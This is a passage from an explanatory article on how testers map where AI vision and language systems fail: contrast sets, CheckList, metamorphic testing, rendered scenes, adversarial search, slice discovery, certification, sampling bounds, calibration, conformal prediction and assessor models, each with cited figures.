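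Rosenfeld and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier Qwen family. A similar set of changes affected 52% of pictures for the 3-billion-parameter model and 36% for the 7-billion one. So larger models are sometimes steadier, but size doesn't reliably remove these failures. All the models in these comparisons are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

There is less evidence about those systems. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports how often models changed their answer about whether a lesion in a medical scan was on the left, the right or both sides.

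| Model and type of scan | Images in reverse order | Question reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, T1CE | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 28.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1CE | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 13.5% | 12.4% |

Most of GPT-5.4's changed answers simply swapped left and right. The order of the images in a scan may indicate where each one belongs, so rewording the question is a cleaner test than reordering the images. Some of the changes could also be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, GPT-5.4 is a recent model, and a doctor would not expect the side of a lesion to depend on how the question is worded.

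In *Lost in Space?* (2026), models judged how the camera had moved from one picture of a scene to another. Swapping the pictures always reverses the correct answer, but GPT-5, the best model, reversed its answer in only 59.7% of 300 swapped pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This fits Marcus's claim that networks don't learn rules that apply to every case. But GPT-5 may simply be bad at judging camera movements, in which case its errors aren't pointillistic.

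### Repairing the test or repairing the model

Once researchers publish a failure, developers can train on it, so a later model may answer the published question correctly without having improved on others like it. Marcus's frog question has been public since 2020, so a correct answer today is weak evidence that a model would get similar questions right.

The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems were probably in its training data.

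Sutskever described a less direct route in Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025. He suspects that the teams creating reinforcement learning tasks at AI companies take inspiration from the benchmarks on which they want a new model to look good. He said that current models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He and Patel both expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well to have the better career.

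Sutskever thinks this training matters so much because the models have a deeper weakness. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said. If they generalized well, practice for one benchmark would carry over to other work. He offered this as a possible explanation and gave no measurements. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a company betting on new research ideas, so he has an interest in the view that current methods fall short.

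The two retraining experiments fit his account, since AlexNet and BiDAF both improved greatly on the kind of example they trained on and much less on new kinds. Reinforcement learning has also produced uneven improvements. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with distractors and rewarded it only for correct answers. With hard distractors, its score rose from 14.4 to 27.2 on competition mathematics but fell from 29.0 to 28.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining documents. The gain in mathematics may have come partly from the model getting better at mathematics rather than at resisting distractors. The same training lowered another small model's overall score when the distractor was a random conversation.

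Newly written variants can show whether a repair is general or limited to the published items. A model that has only learned those items will do worse on new versions that need the same method. By this test, some of the repair is general. For example, o1-mini did as well on new versions of primary-school and competition problems as on the originals, but it did worse when a small edit made the familiar method fail.

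### The case for scale

Many researchers expect larger models, or more reinforcement learning, to solve the problem without any built-in rules. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for this view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge.

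Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that language models' text predictions improve in a regular way as the amount of data grows. Some researchers have extended the idea to robustness. *Lost in Translation* quotes Suriya Gunasekar's suggestion that with enormous datasets, "accuracy/robustness might naturally come from dataset size itself".

Results since 2020 give this side considerable support. Larger models trained on more data now answer questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got badly wrong, without developers having to write rules about frogs or dry cleaners. CLIP's varied training data more than doubled accuracy on unusual views of objects.

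Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed-ended, whereas common sense requires handling situations that nobody has listed in advance. In Nautilus he added that Kaplan measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that such a trend can end. The pixel-shift results give him some support, because models can improve greatly on standard tests without their answers becoming much more consistent when images are shifted.

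Sutskever takes a position between the two. In Patel's interview he said models 100 times larger would be different but would not transform everything. Unlike Marcus, he didn't propose a return to symbols. He expects a better way of learning to exist because people already have one. Evolution might explain why people see and move so reliably, but people also learn mathematics and programming robustly, and those are too recent for evolution to explain.

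He allowed that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching people could be harder than he expects.

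## How can testers find where a system fails?

Testers look for a system's competence boundary, which separates the inputs it handles reliably from those it doesn't. They can edit known inputs by hand, check whether related inputs get related answers, generate scenes to their own specifications, use other models to search for errors, or group the errors they have already found. These methods can prove that a system fails somewhere, but passing such a test proves little because nobody can try every input. Mathematical guarantees cover every input in a region, but so far they work only for very small regions. Testing a random sample can put an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail, but it doesn't show where the failures are concentrated.

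### Writing neighbours by hand

A contrast set is a small group of test items that differ slightly in wording but usually have different correct answers. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that experts list the skills a benchmark is meant to measure, then edit some of its items to test those skills. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right, including the original.

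This contrast set is for an imaginary assistant that answers questions about refunds.

| Shop's rule | Customer's case | Refund? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return within 30 days with a receipt | Maya returns a lamp after 20 days with a receipt | Yes |
| Return within 30 days with a receipt | Maya returns a lamp after **40** days with a receipt | No |
| Return within 30 days with a receipt | Maya returns a lamp after 20 days **without** a receipt | No |
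| Return within **14** days with a receipt | Maya returns a lamp after 20 days with a receipt | No |
| Return within **60** days with a receipt | Maya returns a lamp after **40** days with a receipt | Yes |

An assistant that says yes whenever it sees the word "receipt" gets only the first and last cases right. One that has memorized a 30-day limit gets the first three right and the last two wrong. Testers can therefore use the pattern of errors to guess which shortcut the system is using.

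Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a leading model of the time on each. The table shows the five benchmarks they scored by accuracy.

| Task | Original test | Edited items | Sets with every version right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a text argue for or against a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
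| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a statement about two photographs true? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

The last column isn't comparable between tasks because some sets have more versions than others. The edited items were not much harder for people. The researchers took four of the tests themselves, using items that other team members had edited. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, and their largest drop on any of the four tests was 6.8 points.

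The film reviews also show that nearly all of the model's failures were overstability, meaning that it gave both reviews in a set the same label when the labels should have differed. Each set had one original and one edited review, normally with opposite correct labels. The model, BERT, got 84.2% of the edited reviews right, but it got both reviews right in only 77.8% of the sets. The 6.4% difference is the sets where it got the edited review right but missed the original. That is about its normal error rate on originals, so it almost never got both reviews wrong.

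Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong near an item, but a model that passes may still fail on a similar input that nobody wrote.

CheckList starts from a list of skills instead of existing test items. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. The tester draws a grid with a row for each skill, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and a column for each of three kinds of test:

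- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food."
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the system rate it as more positive.

Templates fill the grid quickly. From "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", a program can produce hundreds of sentences.

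In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on the systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for judging whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Google's system failed 90.4% of the time and the other two failed every time. Changing a place name altered 7.0% of Microsoft's answers, 20.8% of Google's and 14.8% of Amazon's. The place-name errors are closer to pointillistic failure, because a user can't tell which name will change the answer, whereas the negation errors are easy to predict once someone has found them.

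The list of skills seems to be the most valuable part. Eighteen people spent two hours each testing a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, those with only the list found 5.5, and those with the list and templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

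CheckList can miss any skill that nobody thought to list, and passing a test shows only that the system handles the sentences in it. The commercial systems passed fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman", which they correctly rated as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

### Checking answers against each other

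CheckList's invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to know the correct answer. They are examples of metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs are related as they should be. For example, someone who doesn't know the length of the shortest walk between two addresses can still check that a route planner gives the same length in both directions.

A metamorphic relation has the form *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)), where *f* is the system and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two inputs. If the inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *R*ₒ. For example, if *x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁, then *f*(*x*₁) should equal *f*(*x*₂). The tester takes any input, transforms it with a program, runs the system on both versions and records a violation if the outputs are not related by *R*ₒ.

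Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier research for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They implemented 36 of them in a program called LLMorph and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether one statement followed from another (natural language inference). It correctly answered that the first statement neither implied nor ruled out the second, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second followed from the first.

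The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports rates of up to 80% for individual relations. But when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors, and the rest were false alarms. If that share held for all the violations, the models' true failure rate would be about 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026) gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so a tester should check a sample of each relation's violations before trusting the results.

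False alarms arise when a program changes a sentence's meaning while rewriting it. A person has to know which changes are harmless, and this generally takes knowledge of the subject, according to *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the 1998 report that introduced the method.

A violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one or why. In ordinary software, a failed test points to a place in the code, while a language model's error may lie in billions of numerical settings. A system can also pass the test by making the same mistake on both inputs.

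### Generating scenes to order

Templates such as those in GSM-Symbolic let a tester change one feature of a text without changing the rest. A renderer does the same for pictures. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) describe a general tool for this in *3DB*. The user supplies object models and backgrounds, chooses which features to vary and over what range, and picks a search method. The program then renders the scenes, runs the classifier on them and shows which conditions led to errors.

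Leclerc and colleagues used it to investigate ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They noticed that the classifier recognized a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Since mugs in its training photographs usually contained coffee, they suspected that it relied partly on the drink. From each viewpoint, they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. ResNet-18 gave every mixture the same label at only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was more likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee than when it held other liquids. Adding water shifted the answers towards "bucket" and adding milk towards "pill bottle". The investigation took one researcher less than a day.

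ResNet-18 was poor at recognizing the mug even in simple poses on a white background, where it was right only 13.4% of the time, compared with 100% for a lemon. That weakness, as well as the drink, may partly explain its unstable answers.

Rendered scenes are useful only if a system behaves the same way on real ones. To test this, the researchers chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that ResNet-18 got right and five it got wrong, and recreated them in a real room. ResNet-18's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects, perhaps because reflections are hard to imitate.

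Testers who change one feature at a time can miss errors that depend on a combination of two. ResNet-18 was generally very good at recognizing an orange at double size, but it failed at that size in front of one sunlit mountain scene. A tester has to vary the size and the background together to find this error.

Trying every combination quickly requires a very large number of images. Alcorn and colleagues described an object's pose with six numbers, three of them angles. Testing ten values of each number would take a million images per object. The angles tested would still be 36 degrees apart, while Inception-v3 could make an error after a turn of about 8 degrees. Spacing them 8 degrees apart would require 45 values for each angle, raising the total to 45³ × 10³, or about 91 million images.

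Testers can save most of this work if they assume that errors depend on only one or two features.

| What the test covers | Images per object (six features, ten values each) |
| --- | --- |
| One feature at a time | 55 |
| Every pair of values at least once | about 120 |
| Every combination | 1,000,000 |

The middle row is possible because one image tests 15 pairs of features at once. Software engineers call this combinatorial interaction testing. It works well when a pair of values causes an error regardless of the other four features. But a pointillistic failure may occur at only one combination of all six, which 120 images will probably miss.

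### Searching with people and models

Testers can search for errors directly instead of covering a range evenly. In adversarial data collection, people write inputs meant to fool a particular model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in three rounds for *Adversarial NLI*, a benchmark of natural language inference. After each round, they trained a stronger model on the new examples, and the writers then tried to fool that one. According to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), the first target was BERT, and the third was a group of models with a later design, RoBERTa, trained on all the earlier data.

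In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this into a public website where writers look for examples that the model will get wrong but another person will get right. The second condition excludes examples that are merely confusing, as the controls for a fair test require.

Examples written to fool a particular model reflect that model. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) describes SWAG, a benchmark built with models in the loop. SWAG fooled most models when it came out, but BERT soon solved it. To avoid this dependence on particular models, Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without a model in the loop.

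When testers run out of ideas, a language model can suggest more. In AdaTest, a tool by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, a language model proposes tests and a person gives feedback that steers the next suggestions. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made its users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) shows a session with a successor, AdaTest++. The tester had moved from job titles in general to sanitation work, where the model being tested wrongly treated four of six sentences about people's jobs as negative.

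When such a search stops finding errors, the model may still have many. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) gives an example. Ribeiro and Lundberg had used AdaTest to repair a model's handling of six concepts, continuing until new failures became hard to find. A different tool, CoDev, then quickly found about five further types of bug for each concept, with many failures of each type.

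MultiMon needs no person to suggest where to look. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) introduced it in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. It exploits the fact that many image generators first pass the user's text through CLIP, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. If two sentences with different meanings get nearly the same list, the generator will produce nearly the same picture for both, and at least one picture will be wrong. MultiMon works in three steps:

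1. It compares sentences from a large collection and keeps the pairs that CLIP treats as almost the same but a second language model treats as different. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
2. It gives these pairs to GPT-4 and asks what types of mistake they have in common. GPT-4 might reply that CLIP ignores words for quantity.
3. It asks GPT-4 to write new pairs that fit each description, to check that the description predicts further errors.

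MultiMon found 14 types of mistake, including ignoring negation and mixing up where objects are. When the researchers tried its new pairs on five image generators and judged the pictures by hand, the generators made errors on 80.0% of the pairs, compared with 20.5% for pairs from a simpler method. Without the collected examples, GPT-4 produced only two of the 14 types, so it was not just repeating claims about CLIP from its training data.

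These are failures of overstability. The method can't find oversensitivity because it only looks for inputs that CLIP treats alike. What it finds also depends on the sentences it starts with. Only one of the two collections revealed that CLIP confuses past and future.

More recent tools check their findings more carefully. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) looked for cases where a vision-language model answers correctly when either the picture or the question is changed but fails when both are. Each test has four inputs: the original picture and question, the pair with only the picture changed, the pair with only the question changed, and the pair with both changed. VLTest reports a combined failure only if the model gets the first three right and the fourth wrong. A second vision-language model acts as judge and first confirms that all four inputs have the same correct answer.

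The judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those in the samples they checked. Without this step, nearly a fifth of the reported failures would have been false alarms or doubtful cases. On Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, VLTest found 112 to 250 failures of this kind per 1,000 combined tests. These figures come from a deliberate search for failures, so they aren't the error rates a user would see.

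Duan and colleagues also asked whether the two changes interact or their effects just add up. They define a margin, which is the log probability of the right answer minus the log probability of the wrong answer. A positive margin means that the model gives the right answer the higher probability. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original pair, 1 after changing only the picture and 1.5 after changing only the text. The changes lower the margin by 2 and 1.5, so if their effects add up, making both should give a margin of 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is an error. If each change alone lowered the margin by only 0.5, the expected margin would be 2, and an error would mean that the changes interact.

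Only 16.5% of the failures with available probabilities were interactions. In the rest, two changes that were harmless on their own had each reduced the margin. Someone who could see the margins could have predicted most of these failures, but a user sees only two correct answers followed by a wrong one.

Testers can also use a search that aims to make as few changes to an image as possible while altering the model's output as much as possible. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies this to models that spot rubbish in underwater pictures. On CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, this search found failures more effectively than random search.

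### Grouping known errors

After collecting errors, a tester can check whether they have anything in common. Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs, called slices, that share a describable property and have a high error rate. For a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, one slice is patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, so the model learns to detect the drain and misses patients who haven't been treated yet.

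Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a slice discovery tool called *Domino*. It uses a model like CLIP to convert each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists. It groups similar inputs on which the classifier tends to make the same kind of error. It then looks for a phrase, such as "skies without birds", whose list is close to those of the group.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice the model did badly on. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier tools found it in no more than 23%. Because Domino missed most of the known slices, a tester who runs it and finds nothing can't conclude that the errors have no pattern.

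Testers can also mistake chance differences for real weaknesses. Someone who compares error rates for 100 irrelevant properties, using the usual 5% significance threshold, will find about five that seem to matter. Any proposed slice therefore needs a test on new inputs, as in MultiMon's third step.

Some errors may share no property that a person could name. Eyuboglu and colleagues require every slice to correspond to a concept that people understand, so their method looks for failures that would stop being pointillistic once someone described them. If GPT-4 fails on one combination of brothers and sisters and succeeds on another, the failing inputs might share only some feature of the network's arithmetic. A tester can then only record how often errors occur among similar inputs.

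### Guarantees for a whole region

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no small change to a picture will alter its label. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and answers with the most common label. A small change to the original picture changes the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority will still be the most common.

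In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how far the picture can move before the label can change. The simpler form of their result is *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *R* is the radius within which the label can't change, *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. If *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1 and *R* is about 0.5. If *p* is just over 0.5, *R* is close to 0.

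On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right and had a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a total change of 0.5 could alter one of them by half its range or all of them by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

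The guarantee therefore covers faint noise but very little else. If shifting a detailed picture by one pixel changes its colour values by an average of 5 steps out of 255, the total change is at least 7.6, about 15 times the guaranteed radius. A picture of an overturned bus is even further away. With ordinary bell-curve noise, the guaranteed region is always a ball around one picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes and work showing the method's limits.

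The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to measure regions around pictures designed to fool a classifier, and every picture in such a region gets the same wrong label. The guarantee itself has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates *p* from a limited number of noisy copies.

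Formal verification can rule out failures that sampling might miss. A program calculates the range of outputs that a network could produce from any input in a region. Suppose a tiny network gives "bus" a lead over "truck" of 3*x* − 2*y*, where *x* and *y* are the brightness of two pixels. If *x* lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.2 and 0.3, the smallest possible lead is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so "bus" wins everywhere in that region. If *x* can fall to 0.3 and *y* can rise to 0.5, the smallest lead is −0.1, so the proof fails.

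In a network with many layers, exact calculation can take far too long. Faster methods overestimate the range at each layer, and the overestimates build up until the proof fails even when the network would have been right. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that smoothing was the only certification method that had worked on ImageNet.

Neither method can easily guarantee that a language model will give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Someone would first have to define the set of paraphrases precisely enough for a computer to reason about all of them.

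### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random from those a system receives, and the system gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests.

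Testers can compute this bound without a theory of how the system works, but it has three limits. First, it applies only to the population the tester sampled. A bound from an error-free sample of last month's English requests doesn't cover requests in Portuguese, or next month's requests if customers start asking different things.

The 300 inputs must also be independent. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 30 questions, and the system tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the results give little more information than 30 tests would. The limit for 30 tests with no failures is about 10%.

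Finally, the bound gives no information about where the failures are. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows an overturned vehicle and the system gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 300 photographs has a 74% chance of containing none. The system then passes, and the claim that it fails on less than 1% of photographs is true, but a car relying on it would still misidentify an overturned bus ahead.

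### Mapping one system's competence boundary

The methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. A random sample measures how often failures occur, edited neighbours show whether they are scattered, searches find regions that the sample missed, and grouping may reveal a rule behind errors that seemed scattered. A tester of the refund assistant might proceed as follows.

1. Sample several hundred real requests at random and check the answers. This gives the overall failure rate and shows what customers actually ask.
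2. Divide the requests into regions using a list of skills and conditions, such as whether the customer has a receipt and how the shop states its time limit.
3. Sample again within each region, because rare ones will hardly appear in the first sample.
4. Write a variant family around some requests in each region. Include edits that should change the answer as well as edits that shouldn't, and run every version several times.
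5. Have people and language models search for errors, particularly in regions that look clean.
6. Group the errors, propose a rule for each group, and test the rule on new requests.

The result might look like this invented example, with 50 families of five versions in each region that the tester examined.

| Region | Errors in 300 random requests | Families with some versions right and some wrong | Entry on the map |
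| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt, limit stated in days | 0 | 0 of 50 | Failure rate below about 1% |
| No receipt | 297 | 2 of 50 | Fails by rule |
| Limit stated in weeks | 36 | 21 of 50 | Scattered failures |
| Purchases from abroad | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

The second region has by far the most errors but is easy to manage, since the shop can send every customer without a receipt to staff. The third has an error rate of only 12%, but nobody can tell which requests the assistant will handle correctly. The shop could send all requests in the third region to staff, convert weeks to days before the request reaches the assistant, or look for a way to predict individual errors.

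Errors found by the search in step 5 belong on the map as known failures, but they must not be counted in the failure rates because the testers chose them for being wrong.

Testers need larger samples per region when they map many regions. If a tester sets 20 separate limits at 95% confidence, one of them may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 20 are right, the tester needs about 600 failure-free requests per region instead of 300.

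The map also describes only one version of the system. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining can move the failures without changing average accuracy. After an update, the tester should rerun the saved families to see which answers changed. The tester should also draw new random samples, since developers may have trained the new version on the old samples.

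## Can failure on a given input be predicted?

Failure on a given input is only partly predictable. A system's own confidence, or a second model trained on its past results, can often show which kinds of input are risky, but neither reliably identifies which of several similar inputs will fail. People who judge a system by a few of its answers often trust it where they shouldn't.

### The system's own confidence

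A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. To check this, testers group the answers by confidence and, in each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

Calibration is measured over a group of answers, so a calibrated system can still be confidently wrong on particular inputs. Suppose a program reads the dates on 1,000 letters with 95% confidence each time. It gets 890 of 900 domestic letters right, but only 60 of 100 foreign ones. The total of 950 right answers matches its confidence, but its reading of a foreign letter has only a 60% chance of being right. A clerk could learn to double-check foreign letters, but if the errors were scattered, there would be no such group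 to check.

To spot wrong answers, a user needs a system with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination with AUROC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Confidences assigned at random score 0.5 on average, and a system that states the same confidence for every answer also scores 0.5, however well calibrated it is.

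The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system that always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while a perfect predictor scores 0.

A tester can get a confidence score from a language model by reading off the probabilities of the words in its answer, asking it to state its confidence, or running it several times and measuring how often the answers mean the same thing. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yudi Pawitan and Chris Holmes in which different measures of confidence agreed poorly with one another and gave only partial information about whether answers were correct. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback, which most chatbots receive, makes such measures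 less reliable.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system fails mostly on inputs unlike its training data, a detector of out-of-distribution inputs could warn of failures. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple one in 2016 that flags an input when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is low. Other detectors compare the network's internal representation of the input with its representations of training examples, and flag the input if none is close.

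The first method fails when a classifier is confident about a strange picture, as Inception-v3 sometimes was. The second might well flag an overturned bus, but it probably won't flag a picture shifted by two pixels. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have missed the errors that Madan and colleagues found on familiar views.

False alarms are also a problem when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are unusual, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 95 unusual photographs and 495 ordinary ones, so 84% of its warnings are false. The system may also handle many of the unusual photographs correctly, as Gemini did with most rotated objects.

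### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, or in several wordings, and distrust the answer if the replies differ. This works well when errors are independent. If the imaginary System B has a 10% chance of failing each version of a question, it will fail at least three versions out of five only about 0.9% of the time. Taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors but require five times as much computation.

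Comparing answers across a family of versions doesn't help predict System A's failures, because it gets either every version right or every version wrong. If its wrong answers are all the same, five of them agree as well as five correct ones would.

Checking for agreement also misses overstable errors. An assistant that ignores the word "don't" will promise coffee in response to "I don't want coffee", "I don't fancy a coffee" and "Please don't bring me coffee", so its answers agree but are all wrong. A user could catch this by also asking for coffee and checking that the two answers differ. Contrast sets use the same kind of edit, one that should change the answer.

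### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. The table shows a hypothetical system that gets 900 of 1,000 requests right and usually has lower confidence when it is wrong.

| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
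| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 5% | 45 |
| 70% | 14 | 2% | 214 |
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 405 |

More than half of the 100 requests the system declines first are ones it would have got wrong. Later cuts withhold more right answers for each error avoided. Going from 70% coverage to 50% avoids nine errors but withholds another 191 right answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 10% however many requests the system declined.

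A less accurate system can be better if its failures are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night, while the other fails less often overall but at random. A driver can take over from the first system at dusk but can't tell when to take over from the second.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. A tester can, for example, require the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

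1. Take 99 inputs with known answers that the system has not seen in training.
2. For each input, subtract the probability that the system gave to the right answer from 1. This score is high when the system did badly.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for *n* inputs and an allowed error rate *α*, use the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

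If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture that scores 0.80 for "bus" and 0.10 for "truck" gets the single label "bus". A picture that scores 0.45 and 0.43 gets both labels, so the user can see that the system can't separate them.

The guarantee holds even for a poor system, although such a system produces larger sets. If the new input comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right answer is in the set.

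The 90% guarantee is an average over inputs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pictures show upright buses and 50 show overturned ones. If the sets include "bus" for 893 of the upright buses and 7 of the overturned ones, they meet the guarantee exactly but miss 86% of the overturned buses. A set with only one label can also be wrong. If the classifier gives "snowplough" a probability of 0.9 for an overturned bus, the set contains only "snowplough".

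A tester can set a separate threshold for overturned vehicles, which gives that group its own guarantee. This requires enough examples of the group and a reliable way to recognize its members. It doesn't help with scattered failures that share no feature a tester could name. The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs start to come from a different source, and the same is true of the bound from an error-free random sample.

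Open-ended text has no fixed list of labels, so a tester first has to generate candidate answers. If the right answer isn't among the candidates, no threshold can put it in the set.

### Models that predict another model's success

An assessor is a model trained on another model's past successes and failures to predict whether that model will get a new question right. It can warn of a failure before the other model answers, unlike methods that check agreement between answers. PredictaBoard, a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, allows assessors to use the language model's internal signals as it processes the question, but not its answer.

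Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. For each model, they trained 12 simple assessors to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using only the question's text converted into numbers. Most assessors did about as well as chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7.

PredictaBoard's main measure is the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. The best models tested were about 75% accurate. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor could answer a good share of the questions. That share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5%. Results were also lower when PredictaBoard tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of reasoning problems.

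The researchers meant these as baselines for others to beat, so they don't show the best an assessor can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe more successful earlier work. In one study, small language models predicted where larger ones would succeed on certain tasks, which almost halved errors and computing costs. Another trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They did this reasonably well but had trouble with new kinds of task.

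### Rating what each question demands

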